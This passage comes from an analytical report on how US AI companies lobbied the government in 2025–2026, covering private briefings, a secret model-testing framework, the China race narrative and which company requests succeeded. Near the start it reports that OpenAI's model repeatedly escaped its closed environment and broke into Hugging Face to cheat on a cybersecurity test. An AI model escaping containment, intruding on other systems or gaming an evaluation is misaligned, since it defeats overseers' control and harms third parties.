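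The Next Web expected Altman to present a model that had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a proof that outside mathematicians had checked. The model had also repeatedly escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI ran it. In one case it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and carried out more than 17,000 actions in the process.

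These failures gave officials a reason to refuse a quick launch. But admitting them would have been weak evidence of candor, because OpenAI had already publicly confirmed the break-in and Altman would have looked evasive if he had left it out.

Altman also talked to the White House about building tools to slow AI development in an emergency, and wanted the government rather than any company to control them. Such tools could restrain OpenAI as well as its competitors. But OpenAI was also expected to go public later that year, so an early launch of Astra would have been worth a lot to the company. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake to ease political pressure.

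The administration reviewed the model. "But we of course did it," Altman said of the voluntary process in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September, about six weeks after his visit. Without knowing when the review began, outsiders cannot tell whether it was as fast as he wanted.

### The meeting on the testing framework

On 4 August, White House staff presented the new testing framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google also planned to attend. At this meeting the government did most of the briefing, but the companies had already tried to influence the framework's text.

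The companies wanted consistency above all. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained that the government reviewed each model differently, according to a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Partly in response, Bessent proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say in safety reviews. OpenAI still wanted Congress to pass a national standard, Lehane told Semafor.

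Lehane's company had worked with Anthropic and Google on comments about a draft. Yet on the morning of the meeting, Semafor cited people who said those companies had not seen the framework's details. Both reports can be true if officials rewrote the draft. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) supports this reading. Its sources said companies had sent back edits and attendees could not scan or photograph the later version, so they had to rely on memory.

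Much of what outsiders know about the framework's text comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but it did not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, companies would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Several parts of the administration would take part in each review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

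The framework excluded open models, a strange gap in a security review, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had organized a public letter in favor of open models in late July and met Trump and Lutnick the week before the meeting. The timing is equally consistent with successful lobbying and with an administration that already wanted the world to use American open models. No official has publicly credited Huang with the exclusion.

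The framework also had no process for publicly reporting accidents, although the companies' models had just broken into other organizations' systems. Axios' sources did not say whether any company had requested or opposed one. Any edits the companies requested to the framework would show more about their influence than a list of who attended.

### British testers

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), in the Deccan Chronicle, is a Reuters report based on a Politico story sourced to two unnamed people, one of them a senior official. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models.

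That worry is legitimate for a model that can attack computer networks, and the request was for a delay rather than a ban. But a delay could still leave officials without a second opinion when they most need one. The day after GPT-5.6 launched, Fortune reported that a British agency had found the model probably had weaknesses similar to the one that led to export controls on Fable. If the agency was right, Washington had treated two similar problems differently, and outsiders learned of it because an agency other than CAISI had tested the model.

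### How far to trust the reports

The existence of most of these meetings is well established. What people said in them is much less certain.

| Event | What someone confirmed openly | What depends on unnamed or second-hand sources |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2017 meetings | Nothing in Transformer's account | The claim about China, the request for money, the official's verdict |
| The Mythos briefing | That Anthropic briefed the government | Which agencies attended |
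| Amodei's White House meeting | That it took place, and general topics | Officials' suspicions about his motives |
| GPT-5.6 | The preview, the limited launch, OpenAI's objection | Lutnick's conditions, the reason officials gave |
| Altman's July visit | That the government later reviewed Astra | His request for speed, his main topic |
| The 4 August meeting | Almost nothing | Attendees, contents, the ban on photographs |
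| The request about British testers | Nothing | Everything |

Unnamed sources often know what happened but also have reasons to shape the story. A company official might want credit for warning the government early, while a Pentagon ally might want Amodei to look manipulative. The official who spoke of "friendly ears" belonged to an administration in open conflict with Anthropic, so the remark is better treated as one opinion than as a finding.

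Several articles can also rest on one person, so counting articles makes these accounts seem better supported than they are. The "friendly ears" quotation appeared in Axios on 16 April and again on 17 April with a slightly different description of the speaker, so a reader could mistake one official for two. Bloomberg's reports also appeared in the Miami Herald and on a Chinese technology site.

The briefings that leak are not typical. Reporters hear about meetings that involve a famous executive, a fight or a sudden change of policy. They would rarely report on a routine call in which an engineer corrected an official's mistake, or a skillful briefing that alarmed everyone present and left nobody wanting to complain. The known cases therefore cannot show how often companies exaggerate in private.

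These reports are also a poor guide to what companies say privately about China. Altman's 2017 claim is the only detailed threat assessment among them. In 2026 the companies warned officials about Chinese distillation for months, but they also made that accusation publicly, and US agencies later supported it. The other 2026 reports describe companies talking about their own products, which they know better than anyone.

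### Recording the contacts

American lobbying law requires companies to disclose little about closed briefings. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that lobby must report every quarter roughly how much they spent, which issues they raised, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or describe what they told them. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their work for the company over three months, so a chief executive who visits Washington for two days usually does not count.

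The law has other exceptions that could let a company comply fully and still leave no public record of its most important briefing. It covers contacts with White House staff and senior officials but not with most civil servants, so a technical briefing for CAISI's testers would normally fall outside it. It also exempts written answers to an official's specific questions and contacts that the company could not report without revealing classified information.

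Agencies could fill much of this gap by publishing a record of each meeting that lists the date, the participants, the subject and any policy the company asked for. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, already has a similar rule for many of its proceedings. A company that meets with commission officials must file a summary of what it told them, normally within two business days, and can ask to keep sensitive parts confidential. White House visitor logs are less useful because they omit what people discussed, and presidents can decline to publish them, as Trump did in his first term.

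The security objection to publishing meeting logs is serious. If a log showed that a company had suddenly met the National Security Agency three times in a week, a foreign intelligence service might guess that a new model had crossed an important threshold. Companies might also hesitate to report a dangerous flaw if the meeting would become public before anyone had fixed the flaw.

Delaying publication would address most of this. An agency could send the full record to congressional committees at once and publish a shortened version after, say, 90 days. Anthropic chose the same period for its public report on Glasswing, which it promised would cover what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic later let those partners share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. If a company can disclose flaws in banks' software this way,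 an agency can probably disclose the subject of a meeting.

Anthropic's use of hashes suggests another safeguard. A company could publish a hash of its slides on the day of a briefing and keep the slides secret. Years later, a congressional investigator who obtained the slides could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten them. This would make it harder for the company to deny having made a bad forecast, though it would not show whether the slides were accurate or what the speaker added aloud.

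### Publishing the framework

Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. The administration has one good argument for secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train a model to score just below it.

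But that argument applies only to the test questions and perhaps the passing score. Most of what leaked from the framework was administrative, such as which models it covered, who reviewed them and how companies had to store them. The administration could publish these rules without the test questions, as schools do for exams. Smaller developers could then decide whether to take part, and outsiders could see whether the administration applied the same rules to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web pointed out that companies cannot publicly challenge a threshold they are not allowed to see.

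Publication would also let people compare the draft, the companies' edits and the final text. Companies may object that their edits reveal trade secrets, and officials may worry that nobody will comment frankly in public. Agencies have handled both problems for decades by removing confidential business information from public comments, as NITRD tried to do with the responses to the AI Action Plan.

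### Testing a claim before acting on it

Officials could also refuse to base a policy on a company's capability assessment until government testers had reproduced the main results. They roughly followed this rule with GPT-5.6. But the rule would have been harmful in April if it had made Bessent and Powell wait weeks for a full evaluation before warning the banks. A workable version would let officials issue urgent warnings immediately but require testing before any longer-lasting measure, such as a subsidy or an export restriction.

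Each person who gets access to a powerful model for testing gives spies another way to steal it. The framework's access logs and secure storage reduce that risk. Officials could also let British testers work on American premises instead of sending them the model.

CAISI is independent of the companies but not of the Commerce secretary, who restricted Anthropic's models and negotiated with Altman over OpenAI's. If a test result embarrassed the secretary, CAISI's staff could be pressured to soften it. Requiring CAISI to send its results to Congress and the secretary at the same time would help, with the dangerous details in a classified appendix.

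Testing an American model cannot verify a claim like Altman's about a secret Chinese project, so officials would have to ask the intelligence agencies for an assessment made without the company's help and compare it with the claim. Much of that comparison would have to stay classified, but the agencies could publish whether they agreed with the company and how confident they were.

### Separating technical reports from requests

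In his July meetings, Altman was explaining a new model to the government while also wanting to launch it. A company could instead send engineers to explain test results to CAISI and have its policy staff make requests in a separate meeting and document, to different officials. Officials would then have a technical account without a request attached, which they could compare with what the policy staff said and ask about any differences.

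Many engineers own shares in their company and believe in its mission, so they are not neutral. They also answer to the same chief executive as the policy staff, and that executive could tell them what to leave out. A rule requiring engineers to hand over complete test results, including the unimpressive ones, would therefore matter more than who attends the briefing.

Secrecy makes it hard to assign security warnings and policy discussions to different people. Few employees at an AI company have security clearances, and every additional person who learns of a classified weakness could leak it. For the most sensitive models, the same few people may have to explain the danger and discuss what the government should do about it. An agency could still keep separate written records of the two subjects, so that a later investigator could see which was raised first.

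## Studies of how the race narrative spread through the US government

Closed briefings leave few records, so researchers who study the companies' influence have mostly worked from hearings, reports, advertisements and officials' careers. This material shows who used the race narrative and when, but it is weaker evidence of who persuaded whom, because a senator and a chief executive who say the same thing may both have taken it from a third source, such as a newspaper.

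The race narrative combines three ideas: that China is a serious rival in AI, that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, and that regulation would make America lose the race. An official can believe one without the others, and the three seem to have reached Washington in different ways.

### A history from 2017 to 2025

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim wrote the broadest history, a paper that one of them summarized in Transformer. They traced how technology companies used the race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. They put public statements, policies, contracts and careers in order and looked for connections.

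Their account begins with China's 2017 AI plan. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2016, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square. His change of tone may be a sign of bias, because it came as Facebook's hopes of entering China were fading. But China had published its AI plan between the two events, which also gave him new evidence for his warning.

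Defense contractors used the same argument to seek a larger military role for AI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

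Wang made the argument and his company got a contract, but that sequence doesn't show that the company got the contract because of the argument. AI improved enormously over those years, so the Pentagon had reasons to buy more of it regardless of what Wang said.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also appears in this history. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two research organizations that advised the Biden administration on AI and China, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also funded a program that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The article discloses this funding and the foundation's support for the center where the author was a resident journalist. She names the foundation among those who spread the narrative, so she is not obviously protecting it, but readers cannot tell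 whether an independent historian would have given it a larger role.

The foundation's role also complicates the case against the companies. It had close links with Anthropic, but its stated concern was global catastrophe and it had no AI models to sell. If its grantees persuaded the Biden administration, they did so as outsiders with strong views about AI, not as companies seeking favorable policy.

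*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes an earlier paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Those actors include officials, generals and think tanks, so he could be right even if no company ever changed an official's mind.

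### Who spoke first in the Senate

Hearings let outsiders watch companies and legislators exchange ideas. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then did a thematic analysis by marking passages of about three lines, grouping them by theme and writing memos on the beliefs that speakers shared.

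Three beliefs recurred in the hearings: that AI has tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI promotes American values. According to Leach, industry witnesses often voiced these beliefs and senators repeated them, sometimes dropping the witnesses' qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

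In that example the executive did speak first. But in two other pairs of quotations that Leach presents, the senator did.

| Idea | Industry witness | Senator |
|---|---|---|
| AI may cure cancer and help with climate change | Altman, first hearing | Blumenthal, second hearing |
| The genie is out of the bottle | William Dally of Nvidia, third hearing | Cory Booker, first hearing |
| America should not follow China's model | Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, fifth hearing | Chris Coons, first hearing |

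Coons told the first hearing, in May 2023, that China was insisting that its AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party. He had a more direct source for this than any American company, because Chinese regulators had published draft rules a month earlier that required AI-generated content to reflect core socialist values. Leach also places a remark by Dally about preserving the American lead at that hearing, but according to the paper's own witness list, he testified only at the third, in September.

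Companies may have talked to Coons privately before the hearing, and witnesses send written testimony in advance, so the order of speakers does not rule out influence. But these quotations are poor evidence that the industry taught senators to worry about China. They are better evidence for Leach's argument when it comes to the benefits of AI, because Blumenthal repeated Altman's two examples and left out his caveat.

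Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each belief appeared, so another reader of the same testimony might have chosen different ones. The witness list is also ambiguous evidence, because senators decide whom to invite, and a list full of executives may show whose opinions they already valued. The witnesses Leach connects with the industry did not all take its side. Leach classes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although he had signed a public letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models.

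### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies have a longer record of telling officials that regulation helps China. The AI Now Institute assembled much of this record in 2023 from speeches, lobbying papers and news reports. In 2018 a photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony, which included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".

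In September 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that House antitrust bills threatened national security. Former senior defense officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A year later, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

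These examples are good evidence of slant, because companies and their allies used the same warning against quite different laws. They don't show whether officials believed it. The AI Now Institute itself points to Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition, which declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerating domestic ones. China's government was also tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time, which weakened the claim that American enforcers would hold back their own country's champions while Beijing left its own alone.

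Abiri traces the argument through the AI debates of 2023 to 2025 and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that moving faster protects a country better than reducing risk through oversight. Abiri compares statements by companies and officials. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership. Two months later, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing by saying that America would beat China through innovation, not by saddling developers with "European-style regulations".

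The dates are consistent with influence, but a conservative Republican had other reasons to dislike European-style regulation. Abiri writes in one passage that companies "echo" the rhetoric of Trump and Vice President JD Vance, and in another that lawmakers have "echoed" the companies. Who influenced whom matters little for the article's main argument that deregulation would make countries less safe, whoever first proposed it. The article also groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, though Anthropic had not asked for preemption.

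Abiri finds a similar pattern in the Chinese government, where leaders describe AI as a strategic contest and regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing from their 2023 rules on generative AI. The final rules still kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials do not hold open hearings or publish the kind of comments American agencies do.

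An official can believe that the US is in an AI race with China and still want regulation. In his farewell address, which Abiri cites, Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he also called for safeguards. Many Democrats argued that well-designed rules would help America lead. So the companies may have contributed less to the idea of a rivalry with China than to the claim that regulation would decide who wins it.

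Word counts can show which companies rely most on the rivalry with China in their arguments. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Google barely mentioned China in its submission on the same plan, so OpenAI's emphasis on the rivalry was a choice. To show that a company influenced the plan, a researcher would need to find distinctive wording that appeared first in the company's comments, then in the plan, and in no earlier government document.

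### Officials who were already hawkish

The rival explanation is that officials already feared China and companies repeated what those officials wanted to hear. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of academic and policy writing, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy pundits who saw AI, with its military and civilian uses, as key to national security. A review of published work may understate the companies' role, however, because officials publish strategies and give speeches, while lobbyists do much of their work in private.

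China's 2017 plan also supports the rival explanation. Officials and executives could both read it, and if both reacted to it, they could have come to agree without any lobbying. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that race rhetoric was spreading and that it reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership. ÓhÉigeartaigh later became one of the narrative's best-known critics. But the plan doesn't explain everything that companies said, such as Altman's reported claim in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

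Sometimes the government tried to persuade the companies. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on the technology industry to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions. Transformer mentions this appeal while describing how defense companies pushed for military AI, but Esper was addressing companies on the government's behalf. He had been a lobbyist for the defense contractor Raytheon before he joined the government, so the example doesn't clearly separate government from industry.

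Google moved toward the government's position. In 2018, after employees protested its work for the Pentagon, the company pledged not to use AI for weapons. Abiri recounts that it quietly dropped the pledge in early 2025 and wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition. Google may have changed its mind about the danger or the value of military contracts.

Officials can also borrow a phrase to express something they already believe. On 26 January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Liu and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) recounts that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 by that name. The phrase probably came from the industry, but Schumer had been warning since at least June 2023 that the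 Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI, according to a speech that Abiri quotes.

### The commission and the people around it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence provides better evidence than speeches of how the race narrative spread, because it left a mandate, a list of members and a long report. Congress created the commission in 2018 and asked it, among other things, how the United States could maintain a technological advantage in AI, so lawmakers were thinking about competition before the commission advised them.

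Industry had a large part in the commission's work. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The vice chair, Robert Work, had promoted AI as deputy defense secretary as a way for the military to stay ahead of China and Russia.

In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal money for research, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. A critic cited by Leach pointed out that the commission had asked the government a year earlier to fund a national AI research infrastructure in the name of "democratizing" access. Several of these proposals could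 bring business to companies whose executives sat on the commission.

Congress was already worried about competition with China, and a commission with many industry members turned that worry into a program. This looks more like lobbying as Hall and Deardorff describe it, in which companies do useful work for officials who already agree with them, than like companies changing officials' minds. The commission still had influence, because officials can try to stay ahead of China in many ways, and it helped choose which ones they considered.

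The commission, which Congress had created, closed in October 2021. That month Schmidt and another of its leaders, Ylli Bajraktari, started the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. The AI Now Institute describes the project as having the same stated goals as the commission.

Officials' careers connect the commission to later policy. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the October 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission. None of the three had come from a frontier developer, and Matheny had once run the intelligence agencies' research arm. Their ideas seem to have spread among government, universities and foundations more than from companies to government.

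Trump's advisers had closer ties to business. David Sacks had invested in Meta, Palantir and xAI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, though he joined the company after serving as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term.

Biden's officials used the rivalry with China to justify denying it advanced chips, as Anthropic wanted. Sacks used the same rivalry to argue for spreading American technology as widely as possible, and he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, a view close to Nvidia's. Advisers' backgrounds therefore predicted chip policy better than the race narrative did. But presidents appoint people whose opinions they like, so the appointments may reflect a president's views as well as shape them.

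### Where the finish line came from

Of the three ideas in the race narrative, the decisive finish line is the most likely to have originated outside the government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will eventually take over AI research, so that progress speeds up and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader could then develop weapons and defenses that no rival could match.

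Many of the statements that Amadori and colleagues cite for this doctrine come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. They were looking for experts' views, so they would have cited few officials anyway. They also quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic applied a similar idea to companies, telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic evidently didn't invent the idea for Washington. But a forecast that the leader will win everything is also useful for raising money. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his version, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion.

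The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that officials worried in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI, but that their concern then narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. According to Transformer, these ideas became more popular in policy circles in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By January 2025, Axios reporters were writing that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China.

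The timing limits how much of US policy the idea of a race to AGI can explain. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Some officials behind the controls may already have been worried about AGI, but that concern was not yet common in Washington. Older concerns about China's military could have produced much of the same policy.

The idea only partly survived the change of president. Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. OpenAI and Anthropic were still telling the government that very powerful AI was close, so their warnings did not reliably persuade officials. Liu and Widder report that by the autumn of 2026 the White House was describing its talks with China as being about "superintelligence". Models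 had become much more capable by then, which could have changed officials' minds without any lobbying.

### Testing the argument on people

Companies and their allies have also paid to promote the China argument to the public. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites WIRED's finding that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat. Some on the industry's side suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centers, but experts told Capelouto it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving it. The spending shows that its sponsors expected the argument to work, but it does not show whether the argument worked.

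A researcher could measure the effect directly by asking congressional staff whether they support a rule requiring safety tests for new AI models, after telling a randomly chosen half of them that Chinese companies face no such rule. Because the halves are random, a large difference in support between them would be the effect of that information. None of the studies above does this. They compare words, dates and careers after the fact, so they cannot show what the same officials would have thought without the companies' influence.

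Such an experiment would be hard to run well. With 200 staff in each half, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points, so the researcher would miss a modest effect. A survey of the public would provide a large enough sample, but unlike congressional staff, most voters do not meet lobbyists every week. Staff have also heard the China argument many times, so if one more sentence made no difference, the argument might be ineffective or it might have persuaded them years ago.

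Changing the speaker would avoid some of this difficulty. One group of staff could read a warning about China attributed to OpenAI, and another could read the same warning attributed to an intelligence agency. If staff trusted the agency's version more, they would probably be discounting the company's interest, as the cheap talk model predicts. A third group could read OpenAI's warning along with the policy it was asking for. If this group was more skeptical than the first, then the first had underestimated the company's bias.

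## What the companies asked for and what they got

By December 2026 the companies had most of what they wanted on data center permits and federal purchasing, both of which the administration favored before they asked. They got much less on state laws, where they needed Congress to act, and on copyright, which was mostly up to the courts. On chips, Anthropic lost most of the important decisions to Nvidia.

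| Request | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits, more electricity | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Mostly granted in July 2025 |
| More federal use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Granted, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic |
| Federal testing of AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Granted |
| Limits on Chinese models | OpenAI | Government tests from 2025, a wider ban under discussion in 2026 |
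| No controls on open models | Meta | Granted |
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Rejected by the Senate, pursued by executive order |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Trump's spoken support, mixed court rulings |
| Loans, guarantees, purchase commitments | OpenAI | Allowed by a July 2025 order, but no rescue promised |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Granted in April 2025, reversed that July |

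### Why a match proves little

A policy that matches a request is good evidence of influence only if the government would probably have done something else without the request. Suppose officials had a 90 percent chance of speeding up permits if they ignored the companies and a 95 percent chance if they listened. An analyst who started with a 50 percent estimate that they were listening should raise it only to 51 percent after seeing the faster permits. If the chances were 10 and 40 percent instead, the analyst should raise the estimate to 80 percent.

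The AI Action Plan also has more than 90 actions and drew more than 10,000 comments, so almost any action will resemble somebody's comment. Groups that don't sell AI models often wanted the same things as the companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI and CNAS, a think tank, both proposed special zones for data centers with partial exemptions from environmental review.

On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March submission. It listed faster permits, easier federal purchasing and continued testing by CAISI. But companies like to look influential, and Anthropic's list doesn't show that any official changed position after reading the submission.

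### Permits and power

Trump already wanted America to build more power plants. He declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and created the National Energy Dominance Council on 14 February 2025, a month before the consultation closed.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the companies much of what they wanted on construction. It told agencies to create categorical exclusions, which spare whole classes of projects from detailed environmental study, for data center work that normally has no significant environmental effect. It also proposed opening federal land to data centers, considering a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, and connecting reliable power plants to the grid as fast as possible. Three months before OpenAI wrote to the White House about an "electron gap", the plan observed that American capacity had stagnated while China rapidly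 built out its grid.

The companies had less success with their most specific requests. Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts by 2027, but the plan set no target. OpenAI had suggested a national security waiver from environmental review, which would have gone further than the plan's exclusions for projects that do little harm. The White House also left out OpenAI's proposal to put data centers' equipment orders ahead of other buyers'. The companies would probably have included these requests if they had written the energy chapter.

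### Federal purchasing and the Pentagon

The White House had also started loosening the Biden administration's rules on agencies' use of AI before it published the plan. In the plan, it told agencies to give frontier language models, as far as practicable, to every employee whose work could benefit from them. It proposed a purchasing system that would let any agency choose easily among several models, and told the Pentagon to list tasks that AI could take over. The companies gained a very large potential customer, but the plan did not guarantee any of them a contract.

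The general policy did little to protect Anthropic, which the Pentagon declared a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

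Anthropic received the clearest refusal of any frontier developer. It had warned about China as insistently as any competitor, but the government responded to a contract dispute by treating the company as a security risk.

### Testing and Chinese models

Federal testing is a more plausible case of company influence, because the new administration had shown little interest in AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for a federal testing office, and the administration kept the AI Safety Institute, renaming it CAISI in June 2025. Under the July plan, CAISI was to test American frontier models for national security risks and assess "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition.

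OpenAI had proposed a similar comparison with foreign models. But DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese models an obvious thing to test, and groups such as the Center for Data Innovation had also wanted to keep the institute. Whoever persuaded the administration, the resulting program made the companies easier to check. It produced CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 trailed American models by about eight months.

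OpenAI had also wanted limits on Chinese models. The plan called only for testing them, including for Communist Party talking points and hidden backdoors. In August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

Pressure for restrictions continued in Congress. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,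 according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

The chairs' recommendation is narrower than a general ban and fits the evidence better, since a hidden flaw matters more in a power station than in a restaurant app. It would still help American developers, who would lose fewer customers to cheap competitors. The chairs also wanted to build up American open models, as Meta had long urged. In the 2025 plan, the White House had already let developers choose between open and closed release, which was what Meta most wanted.

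### State laws

Preemption needed votes in Congress, and the companies failed to get them even with Republicans in control of both chambers. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The frontier developers were also divided over the moratorium, which Anthropic had opposed as "too blunt an instrument".

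Three weeks later, the Action Plan offered a weaker substitute by directing agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, though it also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Another attempt at preemption, in that year's defense bill, failed too. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, which *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as a national policy framework for AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

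The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The firm noted that states were still passing laws, including laws on frontier models in New York and California. By May 2026 OpenAI was itself promoting state regulation, and people cited by Semafor said the White House had approved of this.

Trump already favored the China argument, so his orders are weak evidence that the companies persuaded him. The Senate vote is better evidence that they failed to persuade others, because many senators who considered China a serious rival still refused to suspend state laws for a decade.

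### Copyright

Trump adopted the companies' copyright argument more clearly than almost any of their others. At the plan's launch, he said that AI companies could not pay for every article or book they used. "China's not doing it," he added, according to Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues in *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*. OpenAI had told his advisers nearly the same thing four months earlier.

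Yet the plan contained nothing on copyright. Trump may have heard the argument from OpenAI, Meta or one of his own advisers, but his agreement changed no law, and courts decided the cases. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found fair use for AI companies, though one warned that such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so it is still unsettled whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted work without permission.

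### Loans and guarantees

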